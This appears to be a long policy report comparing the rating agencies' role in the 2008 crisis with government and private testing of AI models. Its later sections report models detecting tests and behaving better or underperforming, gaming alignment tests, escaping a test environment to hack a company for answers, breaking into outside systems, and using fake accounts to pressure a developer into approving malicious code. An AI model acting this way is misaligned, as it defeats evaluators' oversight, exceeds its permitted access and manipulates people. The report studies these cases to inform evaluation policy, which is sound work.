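AIG had sold insurance on CDOs through contracts that required it to hand over more collateral if its own rating fell. On September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Moody's, S&P and Fitch all downgraded AIG. AIG could not raise the cash it now owed, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

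Ratings were only part of AIG's trouble. Goldman Sachs had asked for $1.8 billion in collateral as early as July 2007, because the CDOs that AIG insured had lost market value. AIG would have been in difficulty even without rating triggers, but after a long dispute over prices, the downgrades meant it had to post collateral immediately.

### Private contracts used ratings too

AIG's customers wrote ratings into their contracts even though no regulator required it. This weakens the case for blaming the law, because sophisticated firms with their own money at risk apparently found ratings useful. Investors had also paid for ratings for two decades before regulators made the first rule based on them in 1931.

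Partnoy knew about such contracts and thought they supported his argument. Traders could have tied collateral to a bond's credit spread, the extra interest that investors demand for its risk. The spread changes daily and should reflect any information in a published rating. He took the traders' choice of ratings as a sign that ratings mattered for reasons other than information. He also noted that European companies, which faced fewer rules that relied on ratings, often did without them, and that S&P rated only 35 British companies in 1989.

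The comparison with Europe is suggestive, although European companies also borrowed more from banks and so had less need to impress bond investors. The argument about spreads is weaker. A rumor can make a spread jump for a day, and a large trader may be able to move it. Two firms signing a ten-year contract might sensibly prefer a slower-moving measure that neither of them controls. Official status probably made ratings a more natural choice, but some private parties would have relied on them without it.

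Timing is a problem for this view too. White dismisses the focus on issuer payment partly because issuers had paid for decades before anything "blew up", but banks had been subject to rating rules for even longer. The 2001 capital rule is a more plausible cause because it was introduced just before the boom and applied directly to securitized bonds. It can explain why banks had strong reason to buy the bonds and little reason to question the agencies' estimates, but not why those estimates were wrong.

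The rules explain the size of the disaster better than its origin. An agency with a bad model could have misjudged mortgage securities under any regulations, but banks would have had less reason to hold so many of them if the rules had not let banks keep less capital against highly rated securities.

### What follows from an AI test

On this view, who runs an AI test matters less than how the law uses the result. Companies are free to ignore CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, and they can stop reading them if the assessments turn out to be poor. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has somewhat more effect because it determines which models the government asks to see early, but the order itself creates no licensing requirement.

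That would change if a law let companies sell only models that had passed, or protected the developer of a passing model from lawsuits, as some proposals would. Developers would then want the pass even if everyone knew the test was bad. They would also have a reason to build the most capable model that scored under the limit, much as insurers had a reason to buy the riskiest bond in a grade. If the testers later found a flaw and withdrew a pass, every hospital, bank and software company using the model might have to switch it off at the same time.

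A tax-funded tester would avoid one of these dangers because it earns nothing from each pass, so it would not be selling a regulatory license as Opp and colleagues describe. But public funding would not remove the incentive to build just below the limit or the risk of a simultaneous shutdown, because both come from the legal consequences of the verdict. Someone who accepts this account of 2008 would let governments test as much as they like, but would be wary of any rule under which a single result automatically decides what everyone else must do.

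## The view that the comparison with rating agencies misleads

People who blame payment by issuers, a shared model or regulation think that bad ratings did great damage and that AI testers could repeat the mistake. Some skeptics doubt that ratings had much to do with the crisis, since most AAA mortgage bonds eventually repaid investors nearly in full and the best-informed bankers lost fortunes on the same bet. Others accept the history but think a bond rating and an AI test have too little in common for the comparison to be useful.

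### How much the AAA mortgage bonds lost in the end

In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee until the end of 2013. Those that began with an AAA rating had lost 2.3% on average. The AAA bonds made from subprime loans did particularly well. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the agencies had overrated AAA mortgage securities only modestly.

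The mass downgrades, which left 93% of the AAA subprime bonds from 2006 with junk ratings, can be consistent with this. Moody's limit for a Ba2 bond, which is junk, is an expected loss of about 4.6% over five years, so a bond can deserve a junk rating and still be expected to repay more than 95 cents on the dollar.

A 2.3% loss is more than 1,400 times Moody's five-year limit for Aaa, but that limit applies to the average loss across good times and bad, and these bonds went through the worst housing crash since the 1930s. If such a crash had a 5% chance of happening and the bonds would otherwise have lost nothing, their expected loss was 5% of 2.3%, or about 0.12%. That corresponds to A1 on Moody's table, four notches below Aaa. A rating error of that size is serious, but it should not bring down a bank. Low interest rates after 2008 probably helped borrowers keep paying, so the bonds might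 have done worse without them.

### Nearly everyone expected house prices to hold

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions* that the crisis came from distorted beliefs, not distorted incentives. They say borrowers, bankers and investors all expected house prices to keep rising, and almost everything they did was reasonable given that expectation.

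Their best evidence is a report that analysts at Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. The analysts estimated how much a pool of new subprime loans would lose under five scenarios for house prices, and how likely each scenario was.

| House prices in the next few years | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by about 5% a year or more (three scenarios) | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| Stay flat ("pessimistic") | 15% | 11.1% |
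| Fall by 5% a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts understood well what falling prices would do. By 2012, after a crash worse than their "meltdown" scenario, forecasters expected losses of about 22% on loans of this kind. But the analysts misjudged the probabilities. Real house prices had risen by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004, so even their central forecast was optimistic.

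Foote and colleagues also looked at who lost money. By June 2008, six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its hedge funds that failed on subprime investments. John Paulson, who made $15 billion betting against subprime bonds, had never traded mortgages before. If insiders had knowingly sold bad investments to outsiders, one would expect the insiders to have gained and the outsiders to have lost.

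The sellers also hid little. Investors could get data on every loan in a pool, including a code showing whether the lender had checked the borrower's income, and they kept buying loans marked as unchecked. Foote and colleagues think investors did so because they expected rising house prices to cover any losses. If that is right, investors might have bought much the same bonds without any ratings, and an honest agency might have approved them.

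Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, replies that other people's mistakes don't excuse the regulators. They don't excuse a rating agency either. Investors could have relied on the general opinion for free, so they had no need to consult an agency unless it knew something more.

AIG fits the skeptics' argument because it didn't rely on the ratings alone. Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that insured CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a credit officer independently analyzed every proposed deal and that the parent company reviewed each one too (Cassano, 2010). He was defending his own record, but AIG did have its own model of defaults. According to Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*, the model did not cover the risk that AIG would have to hand over collateral if the insured bonds lost market value without defaulting.

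Cassano called the insured bonds "money good", meaning that they would pay in full whatever happened to their prices. McDonald and Paulson checked this in *AIG in Hindsight* (2015) by following AIG's mortgage investments until October 2014. Some had their principal written down, so AIG's own analysts had made much the same mistake as the agencies. Some of the CDOs also had managers who could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007, so even a sound analysis could go out of date.

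### What the dissenting commissioners said

Four of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected its report, but only one explained the crisis in a way that gave ratings almost no role. Wallison (2011), in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, blamed government housing policy. He thought it had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and that there would have been no crisis without them. In his view, CDOs only spread those loans around the world. He also thought the failure to foresee the crash explained nothing, because almost everyone fails to foresee every crash.

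The other three, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, pointed out in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that Britain, Spain and Australia had housing bubbles with very different systems of mortgage finance, and that large banks failed in several European countries. An explanation that depends on institutions specific to America can't account for this. This is a fair objection to blaming the whole crisis on three rating agencies, and to Wallison's explanation.

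But they still faulted the agencies. They listed failures in credit rating and securitization among ten essential causes, and wrote that the agencies had "substantially contributed to the creation of toxic financial assets". They also blamed CDO buyers, who were supposed to be sophisticated, for relying too heavily on the ratings.

One former commissioner had expected ratings to be irrelevant, because firms like Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan would know the truth about a bond whatever its label. In a 2018 R Street Institute publication, he said this was one of the big things he changed his mind about during the inquiry. Because he began as a skeptic and then saw the evidence, he is a better witness on this point than the agencies' critics or the agencies themselves.

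### CDOs and forced payments

Ospina and Uhlig's result concerns mortgage securities, not the CDOs built from them. Most of the Aaa tranches of those CDOs failed to repay the promised principal. Foote and colleagues accept this, and think the agencies' main failure was their analysis of CDOs.

General optimism does not excuse those ratings. Lehman's analysts predicted that a meltdown, if it came, would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated subprime tranches, which would have ruined the BBB tranches that filled CDOs. If a CDO's Aaa holders stood to lose 40% of their money in a meltdown, the rating made sense only if the chance of a meltdown was below 1 in 25,000. Even Lehman's optimistic analysts put that chance at 1 in 20.

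Foote and colleagues trace the mistake to a division of labor. Mortgage analysts modeled individual loans, so they could ask what would happen if all house prices fell by 10%. CDO analysts only looked at how BBB tranches had moved together in the past. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small decline in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while their colleagues were building and buying CDOs full of them. Those colleagues either didn't hear the warning or had no reason to act on it.

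The small final losses on mortgage securities also don't show how far prices fell in the meantime. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $4 million of its own money and $96 million that it borrows overnight. If the bonds eventually lose 2.3%, the firm loses $2.3 million and survives. But if they can be sold for only $80 million today, its lenders may refuse to renew the loan. The firm then has to sell at that price, which makes a temporary loss permanent.

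A downgrade can bring that moment forward. Goldman Sachs had agreed not to ask AIG for collateral until an insured bond had lost 4% of its value, but only as long as AIG was rated AA. On Friday, September 12, 2008, AIG's trading partners were demanding $23.4 billion. On Monday, after all three agencies had downgraded AIG, the demands rose to $32 billion, an increase of $8.6 billion that didn't require any change in the underlying mortgages.

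These were downgrades of AIG, not of the bonds it insured, so they show that ratings had power but not that the mortgage ratings were wrong. AIG had also lost about $21 billion in a separate business, where it lent out securities and put much of the cash it received into housing-related investments. McDonald and Paulson concluded that AIG was short of cash and that its solvency was doubtful.

S&P argued, HousingWire reported, that its downgrades only reflected bad credit, but this defense doesn't cover payments that came due because of a downgrade itself. The skeptics are right that people exaggerate how bad the AAA mortgage securities were and that housing would have crashed anyway, but they haven't shown that the ratings were harmless.

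### How an AI test differs from a rating

Moody's can check a grade against the losses on thousands of similar bonds. An AI tester assesses what one new model can do, and the next model may be quite different, so a comparable record is hard to build.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare AI with nuclear power. In the 1970s, American safety analysts estimated the chance of a reactor accident by dividing it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. They could do this because they knew most of the ways a reactor could fail. Nobody has that knowledge of a general-purpose AI model that people use in all kinds of settings. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best methods of estimating AI risk, and they treat how to validate the estimates as an open question.

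This difference makes the warning from 2008 stronger, because an AI tester's mistake may stay hidden until somebody uses the model to do harm. The difference matters less for alarming results, which are easy to check. If testers say a model can break into a certain kind of network, they can have it do so again. A reassuring result is harder to confirm, but an outsider can refute it with a single demonstration, whereas a single default can't refute an AAA rating.

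The CDO ratings also depended on an estimate of how many loans would fail together. A test of whether one model can write a working cyberattack doesn't need such an estimate, so the error that led agencies to give AAA ratings to securities built from BBB bonds has no direct equivalent there. This weakens the comparison, at least for a single test.

Thousands of investors acted on ratings, whereas the results of the classified American tests go to a few developers and officials. These recipients can ask the testers what a result means, and a revised result won't set off a worldwide sale of assets. That makes an AI test less dangerous than a rating. But with a small audience, fewer people might notice a mistake, and the banks that misjudged CDOs were well-informed professionals too. If businesses begin to require that a model pass a government test before they buy it, the audience will be much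 more like the investors who relied on ratings.

Mortgage borrowers don't change how they pay because an analyst is rating their loans, but an AI model might recognize a test and behave more cautiously than it would with customers, or perform worse than it can. This difference strengthens the warning against relying on one tester, because even a well-designed test could then give a wrong result. The two cases are still partly alike, since arrangers ran their deals through the agencies' software and adjusted them until they passed, and a developer could likewise train a model on problems that resemble the test. But a model's behavior could also make the result wrong without anyone intending it.

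AI test results also go out of date faster than credit ratings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. But developers can also change a model to repair it after a bad result, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. An investor who learned in 2007 that a bond was bad could do nothing about the loans inside it. A late warning about an AI model may therefore still be useful if the developer controls access to the model. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

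A mistaken verdict also adds to the danger differently in the two cases. False AAA ratings led banks to hold bonds they would otherwise have avoided or bought less of. A dangerous AI model is dangerous whether or not anyone has tested it. If its developer would have released it anyway, a mistaken pass adds danger only if someone takes fewer precautions because of it, such as by skipping other tests or giving the model more access to important systems.

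### The case for a common assessor

Most organizations that use AI can't test it thoroughly. A hospital may have nobody who knows how to look for hidden weaknesses in a model, and the developer won't give every customer a version without guardrails. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI, note that many of the relevant details are confidential and hard to interpret without expertise, so they want outside auditors who can see information the public can't. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work.

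Sharing the work saves a lot of money. If a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and 1,000 companies want to use the model, separate evaluations would cost $1 billion. In practice, most of the companies would not test the model at all without a common test.

This is a good argument for having a specialist do the work, but it doesn't show that there should be only one. Brundage and colleagues themselves propose several private auditors, partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments to have the necessary skill and speed.

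The argument also applied to ratings. About 2,000 loans backed a typical subprime security, and a CDO might hold tranches of 90 to 100 such securities, so a full check meant examining nearly 200,000 loans. It made no sense for every pension fund to do that. But large investors could have bought the loan data and the software to analyze it, and tested the effect of falling house prices instead of relying on the rating.

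For a common AI assessor to work better than the rating agencies did, its users would have to keep doing the checks they can do themselves. A hospital can't find out whether a model would help someone design a pathogen, but it can test whether the model gives wrong doses when it reads the hospital's own records. To know which checks are left to do, the hospital needs a report that lists what the assessor did not test, not just a pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues would also have each finding come with its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold, whereas an AAA rating stayed in force until someone at the agency changed it.

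Outsiders would also need a way to discover that the assessor was wrong before many people had acted on its verdict. Independent researchers can't rerun the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to get the right score. A second group of cleared experts could repeat the test and report disagreements without publishing the questions.

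## Does public funding free an assessor from pressure?

If payment by bond sellers corrupted the ratings, having someone else choose and pay the assessor should help. American insurance regulators tried this after the crash, and economists have studied the results.

### Insurance regulators hire their own assessors

An insurer's capital requirement depended on the ratings of its bonds, so the mass downgrades threatened to raise it just when insurers were short of money. Becker, Opp and Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2020) that under the old rules, the requirement for mortgage securities would have quadrupled between 2008 and 2009.

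In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, stopped using ratings for these securities. It bought estimates of expected loss from two investment firms instead. PIMCO assessed bonds backed by home loans, and from 2010 BlackRock assessed bonds backed by mortgages on commercial property.

The NAIC also changed the formula so that an insurer needed capital roughly equal to the estimated loss minus any loss it had already recorded. Suppose PIMCO expects a $100 million bond to lose 12%. A life insurer that values the bond at $90 million in its accounts needs about $2 million of capital. One that values it at $88 million has already recorded the whole expected loss, so it needs only the minimum charge of 0.4%, or about $350,000. If the bond had a B rating, the old rules would have required $8.8 million.

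This makes some sense, because an insurer that has written a bond down has already absorbed part of the loss. But capital is supposed to cover losses beyond the expected ones. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, give the example of a bond with a 95% chance of paying $100 and a 5% chance of paying nothing. An insurer that values the bond at $95 needs almost no capital against it, despite a 5% chance of losing the full $95.

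By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old rules. MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association saved $3 billion between them.

Insurers responded by taking more risk. The investment-grade share of the new commercial mortgage securities they bought fell from 92.5% in the two years before the change to 47% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, which the change did not affect, the share fell only from 91.3% to 89.1%.

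Insurers also held on to junk bonds. Becker and colleagues found that junk grew from 22% of insurers' mortgage securities in 2009 to 34% in 2015, but stayed at about 5% of their other bonds. To test whether the capital rules were responsible, they looked at bonds near the cutoffs where the capital charge jumps. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a bond if it fell on the side with the higher charge.

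Hanley and Nikolova (2021) reached similar conclusions in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*. They found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities or raise outside money, and that those that saved the most capital were more likely to buy low-rated mortgage securities. They estimated the total saving at $17.6 billion, according to Ellul in *Paper Spotlight*.

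The new assessors seem to have behaved well. Becker and Opp looked for signs that PIMCO and BlackRock had used their position to help their own trading, and found none. The firms' estimates predicted defaults no better than ratings did, but by then the agencies had downgraded many of the bonds and had less reason to be generous.

The leniency came from the regulators, who wrote the formula. Large life insurers gained the most, which fits the theory that the industry influenced its regulators, although Becker and colleagues caution that this can't prove it. The regulators may instead have wanted to keep insurers from failing, or from all selling at once into a weak market. But either aim would justify only temporary relief for bonds insurers already owned, and the NAIC also applied the new rules to new purchases.

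The same thing could happen at an AI testing body. Testers might measure a model's hacking ability accurately while the officials above them set the threshold so high that no important developer has to change its plans.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could cause heavy pollution have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

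These safeguards did not work well. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years and left the rest under the old one.

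| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats |

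Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest factories, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared the same firm's reports under the two systems, so it was not simply a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors.

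The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus together, and the average fee nearly doubled. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped separately.

The researchers also argue that the changes depended on one another. If they had only raised the fee and paid it centrally, an auditor could have kept the money and still taken a bribe. If they had only added repeat measurements, auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency so that factories would hire them again.

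The experiment therefore gives good evidence for the whole package of changes, but it does not show that changing who pays is enough. It did not test government auditors, because the auditors were still private firms. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure.

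### The pressures on a tax-funded AI tester

The companies that CAISI and UK AISI test don't pay them, so both bodies already have one part of the Gujarat package. But governments have their own interests, and developers can pressure a tester without paying it.

In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, gives the same reason. According to The Daily Signal, the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

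His replacement, Chris Fall, left three months later. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary.

These accounts show that CAISI's director has little job security, though none mentions a dispute over a test result. A director in that position might hesitate to publish something the White House would dislike, but this is conjecture. The reported instruction to pause CAISI's public reports is more direct evidence of political control.

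A government might cut a tester's budget in response to an unwelcome finding, though this is conjecture. The risk is easy to imagine because OFHEO, which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, depended on Congress for its budget every year while the two companies lobbied heavily.

CAISI is supposed to help the American AI industry as well as test its products. NIST (2025) described it as "industry's primary point of contact". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new name, he said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In his letter defending CAISI's right to publish, Budd praised its research for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

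An agency with this mission has a reason to be harder on foreign models than on American ones. NIST lists two model assessments from after the reported pause, and both cover a Chinese company's models. This is a documented bias in what the public sees. It doesn't show that the findings were wrong, and any claim that CAISI has gone easy on an American model is conjecture.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the nonprofits and government institutes that specialize in safety evaluations probably employ only a few hundred people to work on frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the developers. A public tester will therefore often have to hire from the companies it tests, and will lose staff to them.

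An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might soften a report, but this too is conjecture. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators, though long ones could leave a tester short of experts. The removal of Burns points to the opposite danger, since a government that rejects people for having worked at a developer will have few qualified candidates left.

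When access is voluntary, a developer can refuse to give an assessor its next model. Brundage and colleagues don't name a case, but they warn that assessors may avoid damaging findings for this reason.

Testers have lost access to AI models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic held back new models from UK AISI, though nothing suggests that it did so to punish the institute for a bad report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A government tester could do the same, but only if it were free to publish that conclusion.

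### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Some people would rather have licensed private organizations judge developers' safety measures. The main federal proposal for this is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on July 23. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved that summer had reached a floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

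The bill's verification rules apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

1. A private body applies to the Commerce Department for a license as an independent verification organization (IVO). It has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would assess developers.
2. Each developer hires a licensed IVO, which must have access to the records, staff and systems it needs.
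3. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. Adequate means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The IVO also has to describe any limits on its access.
4. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't bury a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the plan is good enough.
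5. The department must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out not to be adequately safe. The IVO can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended a good solution that the developer didn't carry out.

The bill would also make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO's main reason to be careful would therefore be the risk of losing its license.

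This arrangement is much like the old system in Gujarat. There too, factories chose and paid their auditors, and the auditors sent their reports to the regulator, which could take away their certification. Sending reports directly to the government stops a developer from hiding a harsh report, but an IVO can still write a lenient one.

The most promising difference is that the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one. If it chose assessments to check at random and used a different IVO, these checks would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill only permits them and does not require them or set how often they should happen.

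Having few clients also puts pressure on an assessor. Suppose six developers meet the spending and revenue thresholds and three IVOs share them equally. Each IVO would have two clients, so losing one would cost it half its income from this work. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries doubt an auditor's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees, and they admit that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

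Brundage and colleagues also think that banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. Their requirements become stricter as audits claim more certainty. The simplest audits, which they estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, require only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. At the next level, which would cost about $1 million or more, auditors should also have a range of clients and disclose their terms. For audits that claim high assurance, which could cost several million dollars a year, the money must come from someone other than the developer. In January 2026 they called for progress toward new payment models by the end of the year. The FRONTIER Act, which came six months after that call, still has developers hire their own verifiers.

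A central fund might not be hard to add. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could charge a similar fee to pay for assessments. The Commerce Department could then assign each developer an IVO, though this would bring back some of the political pressure that CAISI faces.

### Weil's objection and his insurance proposal

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that IVOs would have the same conflict of interest that discredited the rating agencies, with developers shopping for the most lenient one. Weil thinks the threat of losing a license doesn't solve this, because the government would need experts who could second-guess IVOs to know which were too lenient. Supporters of IVOs want to use private verifiers because they think the government lacks such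 experts.

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the claims, so it would have reason to investigate carefully and insist on repairs. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, as a precedent. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical products were dangerous.

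The proposal works best for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has $10 billion of insurance. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the risk. Weil acknowledges that for extreme catastrophes an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

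Before the financial crisis, AIG insured CDOs with its own money at stake and still misjudged them badly. Weil himself says that bearing the risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

The other reason is that Weil expects the government to have the fairly simple job of setting minimum coverage and checking that insurers are solvent. Insurance regulators had that kind of job in 2009, and they reduced capital requirements by billions of dollars when insurers were in trouble. If AI insurers became important enough, their regulators might do the same, and the insurers would then have less of their own money behind their judgments.

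### What supporters of IVOs say

Supporters of IVOs point out that the current alternative is often no outside check at all. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) cites two disclosures from summer 2026. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone at Anthropic noticing. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them.

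They also reverse Weil's order of events. They think independent verification has to come first, because insurers can't price catastrophic AI risks until they have trusted outside assessments. The point about timing is fair, but insurers could commission the assessments themselves, as the fire insurers did.

Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman leads, developed the IVO model. To address the conflict of interest, it relies on the government's power to revoke licenses (Fathom, 2026). It argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, whereas a testing method written into law would soon be outdated. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

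OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may welcome scrutiny, or it may expect the audits to be manageable, so we can infer little from its support about how strict the audits would be.

Revoking licenses can work only if someone finds the mistakes. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might verify models for years before one caused a disaster. The bill doesn't require the department to wait for that, because a second assessment could show that a model's safeguards were inadequate. Repeating only a sample of the assessments also partly answers Weil's objection about expertise, because it would take fewer experts than doing all of them. In Gujarat, the regulator could rely on engineering colleges for the repeat measurements.

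CAISI would be a natural choice to do the repeat tests because it has experience with unreleased models and its income doesn't depend on the developers or their verifiers. But it would need to be free to say publicly that a verifier had been too lenient with a major American company, and the reported pause on its publications suggests that it did not have that freedom in 2026.

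## Would AI developers that share one tester fail together?

An honest AI tester under no pressure can still be wrong. If every developer relies on it, one mistake in its method could lead it to clear several dangerous models at once, much as one mistaken belief about house prices ruined thousands of CDO tranches. Separate testers would avoid this only if they made different mistakes.

Developers already share testers to some extent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot exercise from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of AI agents working inside these companies acting against their developers' wishes.

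### Where the same mistake could come from

A benchmark can reveal only the abilities that its tasks require. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR knew that its tasks were too easy, but a tester whose benchmark leaves out an important skill may not notice, and will then underrate every model that has the skill.

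Developers can also train their models on problems like those in a well-known benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests, which are meant to measure whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. If several developers train towards the same test, all their scores can improve without any of their models becoming safer.

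Results also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but one who allows 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker has no reason to stop after one attempt, so a government body that allowed only one would underestimate the danger from every developer's models.

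Faults in a test's setup can recur too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

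Testers often use AI models as graders because people can't read all the text a large test produces. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents of this kind, a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of its own risks. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of bad behavior, every tester that uses Claude as a grader may overlook it too.

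A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its risk report, that this may be more common than it believes. Using separate testers would not solve the problem if the model could recognize all their tests.

This is also hard to detect. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models had detected that they were being tested.

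### When a more accurate shared method does worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a method can do harm even in normal conditions. People usually worry that a shared method will fail when conditions change. The paper quotes the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote after the financial crisis that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

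In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

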